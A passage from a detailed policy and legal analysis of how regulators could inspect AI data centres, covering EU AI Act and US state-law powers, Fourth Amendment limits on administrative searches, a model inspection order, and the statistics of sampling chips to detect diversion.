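The term "machine-based" could be read to include the servers that run a chatbot as part of the system, which would let an authority physically check them. It would be harder to argue this for the cluster that trained the chatbot's model months earlier. The case is weaker still if nobody has released the model, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service.

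Another problem is that a company that only owns a data centre and rents out the chips may not be an "operator" under the AI Act, even though it runs the hardware. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer (someone who uses an AI system under their own authority), authorised representative, importer or distributor.

Article 74 also lets authorities carry out inspections and sampling "remotely, as appropriate". Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou think this may let an authority act from outside the company's country, but found no explanation in the Act. Nobody can take a sample of a chip remotely, so legislators probably had software in mind. When Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou wrote, no national court had asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the 2019 regulation, so the courts had given little guidance on how far these powers extend.

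### The AI Office's right of entry

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 75a to the AI Act. The AI Office's new powers began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. AI Office officials can now enter a company's business premises, land or property in the EU, examine and copy books and data, question staff, and seal premises and records during an inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. If national law requires court authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law.

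Article 75a covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot, with exceptions for areas like critical infrastructure. It also covers systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms and search engines. If an unrelated company builds an app on the developer's model, national authorities normally still supervise it.

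The AI Office can therefore enter a developer's premises to investigate its chatbot, but to investigate the underlying model, it can only request information and access. Training compute matters mainly under the rules on models. Officials who came across training records while inspecting the chatbot could perhaps use them in a case about the model, since Article 75a lets them use what they collect for any of the Act's purposes. But they must tell the company the subject and purpose of the visit, which should make it harder to use the chatbot as a pretext.

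It is also uncertain whether the power to inspect covers rented space. Article 75a refers to the premises "of the operator concerned", while the 2019 regulation covers any premises that a business uses for its trade. A developer clearly uses the server hall it rents from a cloud company, but the hall may not count as the developer's premises under Article 75a.

| EU power | Who it applies to | Entry to a building | Physical check of AI chips |
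|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 91 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | No stated right | No; remote access to hosting servers |
| 2019 market surveillance regulation | Makers, importers and sellers of regulated products | Yes, unannounced | Yes, but only for compliance with product rules |
| Article 74 | Companies that provide, sell or use AI systems | Yes, unannounced | Only if the hardware counts as part of the system |
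| Article 75a | Providers of systems built on their own group's models; large platforms | Yes, within the EU | Only if the hardware counts as part of the system |

### Audits under US state law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Regulators can learn from such disclosures how a developer says it manages risk, but disclosure duties don't give officials access to server halls.

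Illinois went further with SB 315. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor must have access to whatever is reasonably necessary. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which can't depend on the findings.

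Whether an auditor could ask to see hardware would depend on which duty they were reviewing. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects a developer's safety framework must address, including catastrophic-risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the developer's own use of its models. An auditor checking cybersecurity could reasonably ask how the developer protects the servers that hold its model weights, and might want to see the locks and cages around them.

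Counting the GPUs would be much harder to justify. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on the law's framework requirements, and LegiScan's list of subjects doesn't include a chip inventory. The right of access also belongs to the auditor, so it doesn't let state officials inspect the site themselves.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill that has not become law, would go well beyond disclosure. Introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, it would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. To enforce a pause, officials would have to check whether large clusters were still training models, and they could hardly rely on reports from companies that were breaking the law.

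### Reporting chips and power in Malaysia

Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. This duty concerns the hardware more directly, and the two figures provide a rough check on each other.

Suppose a data centre reports importing 10,000 GPUs in GB300 racks. They would draw about 19 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If the site never uses more than 5 megawatts, most of the chips must be idle, still in their boxes or somewhere else. Power use above the expected level is harder to interpret, since the extra power could be running undeclared chips or ordinary servers. Someone would have to visit to find out, but a duty to disclose doesn't by itself give officials a right to enter.

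### Access by contract

Two arrangements from late 2026 show how much access companies will sometimes grant to private auditors. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

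These organisations specialise in testing and studying models and don't usually count chips. Employee-like access would get METR into a server hall only if the relevant employees can go there themselves. A developer that rents its chips can't admit an auditor to someone else's building, so a hardware audit would need the data-centre owner's agreement too. The simplest time to get that agreement is when the developer signs the lease.

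### What regulators still can't check on site

Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws give a regulator a clear right to enter a data centre and check how many AI chips it contains, which chips they are, or whether they are genuine. The AI Office may be able to read records on a company's premises to learn who uses the chips and what they have computed, but only in the EU and only at companies that Article 75a covers.

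There is a reasonable case for leaving things this way. Current AI laws mostly cover how models behave and how developers manage risk, and evaluators can test a model without knowing how many chips trained it. At a large site, source code and training logs also reveal far more about a run than a GPU count would. Remote access keeps visitors away from coolant lines, leaves the cluster running, and exposes less about the site.

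This evidence is limited because the company under investigation supplies it. Logs from one cluster don't cover a second cluster that the company hasn't declared, and a document can't show that a machine is still in its rack. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, replica servers carried the right labels, so the paperwork could have matched while the real machines were in China. Employees may report what the documents leave out. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, but a regulator can't plan inspections on the assumption that somebody will use it.

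How much this matters depends on the rule a regulator has to enforce. Documents and software access are probably enough for most of what the AI Act now requires of a company that sells its model in the EU, because the regulator can test the model itself. They would not be enough to enforce a limit on training, because a developer that broke the limit might never release the model and would have a strong reason to leave the cluster it used out of its records.

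## Setting the scope of a search

A regulator with the right to enter a data centre still has to decide what its inspectors may do there, and may have to defend that decision to a judge. Reading the labels on one company's racks takes a few hours and exposes little, but copying the drives in those racks could expose the files of thousands of people who have nothing to do with the inspection.

Courts in the United States and Europe worked out the main limits on the scope of a search in cases about warehouses, junkyards, hotels and cartels. None of the cases involved AI chips, so applying these limits to a server hall is partly guesswork.

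### How US courts limit regulatory inspections

An administrative search is an inspection to check compliance with regulations, not to find evidence of a crime. American cities had inspected buildings without warrants for about 150 years when the Supreme Court decided two cases on the same day in 1967.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a case about a home, the U.S. Supreme Court required a warrant for routine inspections if the occupant objects, but made the warrant easy to get. Police need probable cause, which normally means specific grounds to suspect the place they want to search. Housing inspectors can get a warrant based on a reasonable assessment of conditions across the area, without evidence against the particular building.

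In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to businesses. A man had been convicted and given a suspended $100 fine for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a routine citywide inspection. The Court reversed the conviction. It compared the inspector's demand to an administrative subpoena, a written order for documents that an agency can issue itself. The recipient can contest the subpoena in court before facing a penalty, and it must be limited in scope, relevant and specific. The Court saw no reason to put looser limits on entering a business's building than on demanding its documents.

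In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what a warrant adds to an inspection. A workplace-safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The agency's selection process had picked the company, and nobody had complained about it. The owner asked for a warrant, and the Court agreed that he was entitled to one. A judge can check that a statute authorises the inspection and that the agency chose the site under a plan with neutral criteria. The owner also learns from the warrant what the inspectors may look at, and they are expected to stay within those limits.

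The agency also believed it could examine a wide range of company records without a warrant. The Court rejected this in a footnote, adding that careful limits are particularly important for documents. The footnote matters for data centres because servers store documents.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court approved a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard. Five plainclothes police officers had asked the owner for his licence and his record of cars and parts, and he had neither. They copied vehicle identification numbers, checked them against a police computer and found that he possessed stolen vehicles and parts.

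The Court relied on an exception for "closely regulated" businesses, which it had first recognised for liquor sellers in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). People who enter such a trade know that inspectors will come, so they can expect less privacy. Under *Burger*, a warrantless inspection of such a business is reasonable on three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
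2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. Owners must be able to tell from it that inspections will happen and what they will cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The US Supreme Court upheld a New York law that allowed officers to inspect only vehicle dismantlers and related businesses, and only during business hours. Officers could examine only the records and the vehicles or parts that owners had to record. An inspection of AI chips could follow the same pattern, with serial numbers replacing vehicle numbers and the declared inventory replacing the junkyard's record book.

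The most recent of the main cases, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), made warrantless inspections harder to justify. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down because it gave owners no opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker reviews the demand before the owner faces a penalty.

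The review can be light. An officer can fill in a subpoena form on the spot, and a hearing is needed only if the owner objects. If the officer suspects that someone will alter the records before the hearing, the officer can guard them. The police can also get a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without telling the owner, and arrive unannounced.

### Is a data centre "closely regulated"?

The majority in *Patel* counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years of cases: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* reads the 5–4 decision as narrowing the exception for such industries.

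Lower courts have applied the exception more broadly. Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026) lists pharmacies, day care centres, fisheries and jewellers among the businesses it now covers, and the Ninth Circuit's *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021) added California's massage industry. In November 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a Maine rule requiring lobster boats to share their location whenever they are in the water, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). One of the fishermen asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but it declined on 5 October 2026, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves lower courts free to keep applying the exception broadly.

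Whether a business counts as closely regulated can be uncertain. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit sent a Kansas case back to the trial court to decide that question for a dog kennel business. A summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center lists some of the relevant factors: the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and the potential threat from the industry.

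The argument for including AI data centres starts with the chips, which King & Spalding's *Navigating Enforcement Risks Facing Data Centers* describes as highly regulated. Export rules are meant to keep chips in traceable channels and away from prohibited buyers, and the Court in *Burger* described the aims of federal gun law in the same way. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* describes growing oversight of data centres themselves, including a proposed federal rule that would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The industry's newness need not rule it out. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines and quarries, the U.S. Supreme Court gave more weight to how pervasive and regular the regulation is than to its age. It warned that otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be subject to warrantless inspection.

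Most of the regulation, however, concerns selling, exporting or renting chips. A company that buys chips for its own cluster in Texas does not need a federal AI licence to run them, and has no reason to expect regular visits from chip inspectors. It does need building and electrical permits, but so do many other businesses, and the Court in *Patel* refused to treat ordinary licences, taxes and hygiene rules as close regulation. Google filed a brief in that case opposing a wider exception, and the Court cited it when warning that almost any business could otherwise qualify. Congress also could not make such a company count as closely regulated just by authorising inspections. The dissent in *Burger* called it "obvious bootstrapping" to use a power of inspection as proof of close regulation.

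The second argument is stronger under the law at the end of 2026. A typical data centre runs online shops, hospital systems and email, and its ordinary work is no more dangerous than a hotel's. Congress could make a better case for warrantless inspection of a narrow class of site, such as clusters large enough to train frontier models, if it licensed them and set detailed rules for running them. Even then, a court might find that inspectors could do their job with warrants.

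### What a statute would need

If Congress wanted to rely on the closely regulated exception, the statute would need to:

- define which clusters it covers, for instance by number or total performance of chips, and explain the danger
- regulate how operators run those clusters, and require an inventory of chips by serial number
- say who may inspect, at what hours, roughly how often and how they choose sites
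- limit inspections to the chips, the inventory and a few related records

*Patel* shows why the third item matters. The Los Angeles rule would have failed even if hotels had been closely regulated, partly because it let police choose which hotels to search and how often.

If data centres do not count as a closely regulated industry, the statute should let inspectors apply for administrative warrants under a neutral plan for choosing sites, including *ex parte* warrants, which a court issues without first hearing from the operator. For records, it should provide subpoenas that operators can contest before facing a penalty. It should also say what inspectors may guard while they wait for a ruling.

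Congress would be wise to include the warrant procedure in either case, so that inspections could continue if a court rejected the exception. The Animal Legal & Historical Center also describes a ruling that struck down surprise warrantless inspections of boarding and training kennels. The court noted that the state could already seek administrative warrants but had never done so. It also barred the state from making kennel owners waive their Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence, so a court might also reject a data-centre licence that required consent to every future search.

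A licence could still require one inspection before a cluster starts work. In *See*, the Court did not question licensing programmes that inspect a business before it opens. Before a data centre opens would be an unusually good time to record every serial number, since the drives hold no customer data and no training run has to stop. Later inspections could then focus on what had changed.

### Business premises in Europe

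Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. An authority can interfere with these only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as protecting national security or preventing crime.

The European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to companies in *Colas Est v. France* (2002). In 1985, French officials investigating road builders had raided 56 companies at once and taken several thousand documents without a judge's permission. The Court held that a company's offices can count as its "home" under Article 8. It accepted that officials might have wider powers over business premises than over private homes. But it found a violation because French law gave officials too much freedom and the companies too little protection.

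To count as necessary, an interference must be proportionate, which means it must be suitable for its aim, no more intrusive than it needs to be, and not excessive compared with what it achieves. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether 1,200 servers are still in a hall. Copying their drives would be unsuitable, because the files would not answer the question. Opening every chassis might answer it, but would be more intrusive than necessary if reading labels and testing a sample would do. Shutting down the hall for a week to find one missing server would be excessive even if no gentler method existed. US courts ask whether a search is reasonable, a test that overlaps with proportionality but doesn't generally require the least intrusive method.

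Competition law is the closest guide for EU inspections, since the European Commission has long had powers in that field like those the AI Office received in 2026. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Commission had inspected the German railway company to investigate discounts on electricity for trains. Before the inspection, it told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. The inspectors returned with documents about the terminals, and the Commission used these to order two more inspections.

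The EU's Court of Justice annulled both later decisions because the Commission had primed its inspectors to look for something other than the stated subject of the visit. Inspectors may search only for material related to that subject. Lawyers use the term "fishing expedition" for a search made without a defined suspicion, in the hope that something turns up. The Court did not object to the lack of a prior warrant, because the company could challenge the inspection in court afterwards.

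Random checks are harder to fit into the EU competition model than into American law. An American inspector can get a warrant because a site was chosen by a neutral method, but the European Commission needs reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement before it orders an inspection in a competition case. If the EU wanted random counts of AI chips, it would be safer to authorize them explicitly.

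*Nexans v Commission* (2020) arose from an investigation of a suspected power-cable cartel. Commission inspectors copied data from employees' computers before checking whether all of it was relevant, then sealed the copies and searched them in Brussels with the company's lawyers present. The Court of Justice allowed this because the company kept the same protections it would have had on site. The Commission could put only relevant documents in its file.

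The method would work for a developer's own purchase records or training logs, but it is poorly suited to a cloud server. Nexans was the company under investigation, and the computers belonged to its employees. A single server in a data centre, however, may hold data from hundreds of customers who would not have a lawyer present.

### Several tenants in one hall

Many AI chips are in colocation data centres, where several companies rent racks or locked cages in one building and use its power, cooling and network connections. An article excerpted by Drudge Retort says that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. It also warns that someone with access to a neighbour's racks could plant a spying device or swap a component. Other tenants could reasonably worry that a visiting inspector would do the same, and an escort would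 protect both the tenants and the inspector.

The owner of the building may be glad to let inspectors in, but can only consent to a search of the owner's own space. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that police could not search a rented house on the landlord's permission, and a tenant with a locked cage has a similar argument. The tenant may in turn rent its servers to customers. An order therefore has to be clear about whose equipment it covers, and it can set the boundary in several ways:

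- **By rack.** Inspectors can see the boundary, and neighbours can tell if someone crosses it. The weakness is that staff can move a server to another rack before the visit.
- **By serial number.** The order follows the machine wherever it goes in the building, but can't cover undeclared machines whose numbers nobody has given the regulator.
- **By tenant.** This protects everyone else in the hall. It depends on an accurate list of tenants, and a company hiding chips could rent a second cage under another name.
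- **By time.** The order needs a window for the visit and a separate period for the records. A regulator checking this quarter's inventory has no need for five years of invoices.
- **By question.** Inspectors can use the question to settle cases that the other limits missed. If the question is whether the chips are present, a photograph of a serial number helps answer it and a photograph of an engineer's screen does not.

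The scope of a visit usually needs to combine tenant, rack and serial numbers. Inspectors use the tenant and rack to decide where to start, and the list of serial numbers to follow a declared server that has moved, once they have permission to enter the new cage.

### Hardware and what it contains

The broadest orders, which regulators might like for their flexibility, would let inspectors examine "the servers and everything on them". This would turn a count of machines into a search of stored data. The people who own the data may not know about the inspection, and their files would not show how many chips a rack holds.

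American law gives customers some protection here. Under the third-party doctrine, courts have sometimes held that people who give information to a company lose their right to keep it from the government. But on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that making a technology company turn over users' location data is a search (Daley, 2026, *Justices Clarify Geofence Warrant Standards*). By six votes to three, the justices rejected the argument that users had given up their protection because Google stored the data (National Law Review, *Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Extends Fourth Amendment Protection to Location Data*). The decision concerned a robbery investigation and did not settle whether the warrant was valid, but it makes it harder to argue that customers have no say over their files because the files are on someone else's server.

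Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that governments can probably require cloud companies to report objective measurements, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long, but that access to encrypted customer data is much more likely to be an unconstitutional search. Such access is also difficult in practice. Customers of the largest cloud companies can keep their own encryption keys, and they can use confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data while the chip is processing it, so that even the cloud company can't read it. An order to disclose such data could force the company to build a way to access it, which Lu argues would also violate the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech.

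*Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) raises concerns about regulators collecting data on individuals from companies like Uber and Airbnb "under the guise of regulatory oversight". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* argues that an administrative search is reasonable only if it is connected to the government's interest. The Chamber represents businesses that would like fewer inspections, but the principle is sound for AI hardware. For example, a regulator tracking where chips are has good reason to read their serial numbers, but no good reason to read a hospital's database on the same machine.

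Regulators also want to know what chips have computed, which serial numbers don't show. Inspectors investigating compliance with a training limit may have good reason to see job logs and, in a few cases, the training code. They should request a separate search for these, naming the run, the dates and the type of record, and explain why less sensitive measurements were insufficient. A judge can then weigh that intrusion on its own. Otherwise the regulator could get an order to count chips and decide on site to read whatever it found.

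### Chance finds

Inspectors will sometimes see things they did not come for. In *Burger*, the Court held that discovering evidence of another crime does not make a proper administrative inspection illegal. The officers had also taken a wheelchair and a walker that had been in a stolen vehicle, but the Court did not decide whether taking them was within the scope of the inspection.

An official can't use a regulatory inspection to avoid the stricter requirements for a different kind of search. In May 2025, a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid because the government was seeking it under a lower standard than a criminal warrant requires, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use*.

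European competition law has a similar effect. The Commission can't directly use documents for a purpose outside the inspection decision, but it can open a new investigation because of something inspectors came across by chance. The AI Office has more freedom to reuse what it collects under the AI Act, so the stated subject of each visit may be the main limit on what its officials collect.

In a server hall, a sensible rule would depend on how the inspector came to see the item. If a crate of undeclared AI chips is in an aisle that inspectors have to walk through, they can note it, photograph the outside and apply for another order, but they should not open it. If they see a neighbouring tenant's name or an engineer's open email, they should leave it out of their notes unless it shows an immediate danger. Inspectors should not treat something they found by searching a customer's files as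 a chance find.

### A model order for a hall of 2,000 servers

Suppose a hall has 250 racks with eight servers each. Tenant A, an AI developer, has declared 1,200 servers in racks 1 to 150, with eight AI chips in each server. Tenant B, a cloud company, has 600 servers, and Tenant C, a hospital group, has the other 200. The regulator does not suspect anyone and selected Tenant A at random. A judge could issue the following order.

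| Term | Limit |
|---|---|
| Question | Are Tenant A's 1,200 declared servers in this hall, and do they contain the declared chips? |
| Reason | Random selection under a published plan, with the result attached |
| Place | Racks 1 to 150 and Tenant A's spare-parts room; shared areas only to reach them |
| Hardware | Labels on all 1,200 servers; chip serial numbers in 60 servers that inspectors choose at random on the day |
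| Method | Looking, photographing labels, and watching Tenant A's staff run an inventory command; no opening or powering down |
| Records | Tenant A's chip inventory, and its delivery and removal records for the past 90 days |
| Stored data | No access to customer files, model weights, training data or users' queries |
| Time | One visit within 14 days of the order, lasting up to two consecutive working days, between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. |
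| People | Four named inspectors, with escorts from Tenant A and the building's owner |
| Other tenants | No opening, photographing or recording of racks 151 to 250 |
| If a check fails | The same inventory command on the other seven servers in that rack; a new order for anything more |

Inspectors can do the job within these limits. If reading a label takes 30 seconds and an inventory check takes ten minutes, one pair of inspectors could read the labels on all 1,200 servers and run inventory checks on 60 of them in 20 hours. Two pairs could finish in ten. If 5% of the servers had the wrong chips and the inventory command reported them accurately, 60 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of those servers. Running the inventory check on all 1,200 would take one pair another 190 hours for a modest gain.

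The order's main weakness is that Tenant A could have moved chips into a neighbour's racks or could be renting racks under another name. Inspectors would notice missing servers but could not search neighbouring racks for them. The building owner's power readings for each cage might justify a second order, for instance if the hospital group's 25 racks were drawing as much power as racks full of AI chips. Requiring a second order is better than letting inspectors search all 250 racks from the start, because they would examine the hospital group's equipment only if there were evidence about it.

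Tenant A would have a quick way to challenge the order:

1. On arrival, inspectors give copies to Tenant A and the building's owner. They wait up to an hour for Tenant A to reach a lawyer.
2. Tenant A can object by video call to a duty judge, for example because the order lists the wrong racks or because a command would reveal customer data.
3. Inspectors carry on with anything that Tenant A does not dispute. They can stop people from taking hardware out of the hall, but the servers keep running.
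4. The judge rules within 24 hours, and Tenant A faces no penalty for its objection before then.
5. Afterwards, any of the three tenants can ask a court to order the return or deletion of material that inspectors collected outside the order.

In the United States, the judge's warrant would already provide the review that *Patel* requires, so the video hearing goes beyond the constitutional minimum. The hearing is worthwhile because the judge who signed the order had heard only from the regulator and could easily have missed a mistake in the rack numbers. Separate rules determine who pays if inspectors damage something while following the order. Inspections between countries also need managed access, which lets the inspected party shield secrets while still answering the inspectors' questions.

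### Surprise and prior review

Regulators often argue that asking a judge before an inspection would give operators time to hide violations. In *Burger*, the Court agreed that surprise was crucial because stolen cars can pass through a junkyard quickly. AI servers take longer to move, because replacing hundreds of heavy, liquid-cooled trays requires planning and leaves delivery records. An operator with two weeks' notice could fill the racks with replicas, but could do much less during an afternoon-long hearing, particularly with an inspector at the loading bay.

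A guard at the door cannot protect digital evidence, because someone in another country can stop a training job or delete its logs in seconds. If the inspection needs logs, inspectors should arrive with an order requiring the operator to preserve them. The operator can make a sealed copy, as in *Nexans*, which nobody reads until the judge has resolved any objections.

How much work this would create for judges depends on how often operators refuse. The Court has assumed since *Barlow's* that most businesses will consent. Justice Clark, dissenting in *See*, was less optimistic. In San Francisco, where the law required people to let inspectors in, there had been fewer than ten refusals in a year, but under Portland's voluntary programme residents had turned away 2,540 of 16,171 visits, or about one in six. Large AI developers may refuse more often than residents did, because they have more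 secrets to protect and more lawyers. But there are far fewer large clusters than homes, so judges could cope even if every operator objected.

The best arrangement for a planned inspection is therefore to get a judge's approval in secret, arrive unannounced and deal with objections the same day. This would keep most of the benefit of surprise and still give the operator a neutral person to call. Secrecy is hardest to keep in the last few minutes, because inspectors at a shared building must pass a security desk that may normally call the tenant before letting visitors through. The order should bar the building's owner from making that call until the inspectors have reached the hall.

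## Counting and identifying chips on site

Nobody can tell by eye whether a hall holds 9,900 chips or 10,000. To count them, inspectors need the operator's declaration and their own copy of the supporting records before they inspect the racks.

### Records and credentials

Avellar and Grunewald would have the company give inspectors a file in advance containing the export licence, the end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will escort them. Requesting the file a week before a surprise visit would alert the company. If the company instead filed an updated inventory every quarter, inspectors would have most of the same records without revealing when they will come.

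BIS already has some of this information from licence applications and export filings, although these cover shipments, not current stock. Even without an inventory, inspectors can catch a crude lie, such as a company's claim that all 10,000 chips it bought are at a site with room for only 1,000.

The records also have to list the building where each chip is located, which may not be in the buyer's country. In 2025, US and Singaporean officials inspected the premises of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over suspected chip diversion. Singapore's prime minister has since said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia never entered Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

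On arrival, inspectors compare their escorts' identity documents with the names in the file. If someone claims to work for an outside firm, the inspectors should call that firm on a number they found themselves. They then ask the operator to sign a final inventory that lists the position of every chip and notes any away for repair, so that the operator can't later explain a missing chip by producing a new list.

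### Walking the racks

Ten thousand chips require 139 GB300 racks, which hold about 2,500 compute trays. At 30 seconds a label, one pair of inspectors would need 21 hours to read every tray's label, and four pairs could finish in just over five. The inspectors compare each label with the rack map and mark empty slots and misplaced trays.

Inspectors should also walk through the storerooms and the loading bay. They should check crates with unfamiliar brand names, because smugglers can disguise chips as something else. The Korea Times describes a suspected smuggling ring in Texas that allegedly replaced Nvidia labels on shipments with the name of a fake company.

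Inspectors can quickly check a whole rack with a power meter, because a rack of replicas draws almost no power. A low reading could also come from a genuine rack that is idle, so inspectors can ask the operator to run a demanding calculation on it and see whether the reading rises.

### How many chips to check

Checking every chip is slow, so inspectors normally check a random sample. The sample size depends on how many missing or false chips they are prepared to overlook.

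Let N be the number of declared chips, K the number that are missing or false, and n the number inspectors check. The inspection fails if all K bad chips happen to be among the N − n that nobody checks. The chance of this for the first bad chip is (N − n)/N. If it escapes, N − 1 chips remain, of which N − n − 1 are unchecked, and so on for all K:

P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − K + 1)/(N − K + 1)

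Each factor equals 1 minus n divided by its denominator. The denominators run from N down to N − K + 1, so their average is N − (K − 1)/2. Using that average in every factor gives a close approximation:

P(miss) ≈ [1 − n/(N − (K − 1)/2)]^K

If inspectors want a chance c of finding at least one bad chip, they set P(miss) to 1 − c and solve for n:

n ≈ [N − (K − 1)/2] × [1 − (1 − c)^(1/K)]

With 10,000 declared chips, 100 bad ones and a 95% chance of detection, the sample size n is 9,950.5 × 0.0295, or 294 after rounding up. The table gives sample sizes for other cases with 10,000 declared chips.

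| Missing or false chips | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | 90 |
| 100 | 294 | 448 |
| 50 | 581 | 878 |
| 10 | 2,588 | 3,689 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

The size of the site makes little difference if the bad chips are a fixed share of the total. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% of them bad, a sample of 298 still gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip. If only a few chips at a large site are bad, inspectors have to check many more to find one.

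A clean sample of 294 therefore doesn't prove that the other 9,706 chips are genuine. An operator who had sold 20 of the 10,000 chips would escape detection about 55% of the time. Twenty missing chips could be a serious export violation but would add very little to a large training run, so whether this matters depends on the rule being enforced. Repeating small thefts across sites raises the risk of being caught. If 10 chips were missing from each of 20 such sites, a sample of 294 at every site would have a 99.7% chance of detecting at least one missing chip.

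### Drawing the sample

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which chips inspectors will choose. Inspectors should draw the sample after the operator signs the inventory, reveal a few positions at a time and go straight to them. Otherwise the operator's staff could move genuine trays into the chosen slots. In a treaty inspection, the two sides might not trust each other to choose randomly, so each can write down a secret number. They then reveal both numbers at the same time and feed the sum into an agreed random-number program.

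Sampling trays is usually more practical than sampling individual chips, because inspectors can check the four GPUs in a GB300 tray together. But a replica tray lacks all four GPUs, so 100 chips may be missing from only 25 of 2,500 trays. Inspectors would need to sample 281 trays for a 95% chance of finding at least one replica, almost as many as the 294 chips in the simpler calculation. If they take at least one tray from each of the 139 racks, they will also be certain to check every rack made up entirely of replicas.

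Inspectors who draw a sample of entries from the inventory can find declared chips that are missing, but not chips that the operator left off the list. To look for those, they also have to choose some trays from the floor and look them up in the inventory.

The formula also assumes that each check is always right. If inspectors recognise a false chip only half the time, they need a sample of nearly 600 instead of 294. A more accurate check adds work per chip, but it can save as much work by reducing the sample.

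### What a serial number can trace

Each tray has a label showing its serial number. To get the serial numbers of the GPUs inside, inspectors normally have staff run an inventory command. The inspectors photograph each label with the matching line of the inventory, using a camera that records the time and location.

A serial number is most useful when someone can look it up in the manufacturer's records. In November 2026, Bloomberg journalists used one to trace a rack in China, to which it is illegal to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a US licence. Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The filings gave the rack's serial number and placed it at a Shanghai data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The journalists entered the number into a public warranty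 database, which listed Taiwan's Gigabyte as the manufacturer and gave a model name matching Gigabyte's GB300 rack.

Gigabyte has declined to name the original buyer. On 30 November it said that it had shipped the rack, a sample unit, to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Newsbricks. It said it had the necessary export licences and that the buyer had signed a contract prohibiting resale. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation, but has not explained how the rack reached China.

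If anyone had visited the Malaysian customer and asked to see the rack, an inspection might have revealed months earlier what the loan filing did. The filing was also a lucky find. Another company at the data centre disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so the journalists had much less to work with. A serial number on a document doesn't prove that the machine is there, because a borrower could copy one from a rack in another country. An inspector would still want to see the rack running.

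### Replicas with copied labels

In the Super Micro case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be the end user. Many of the servers allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes, including about $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

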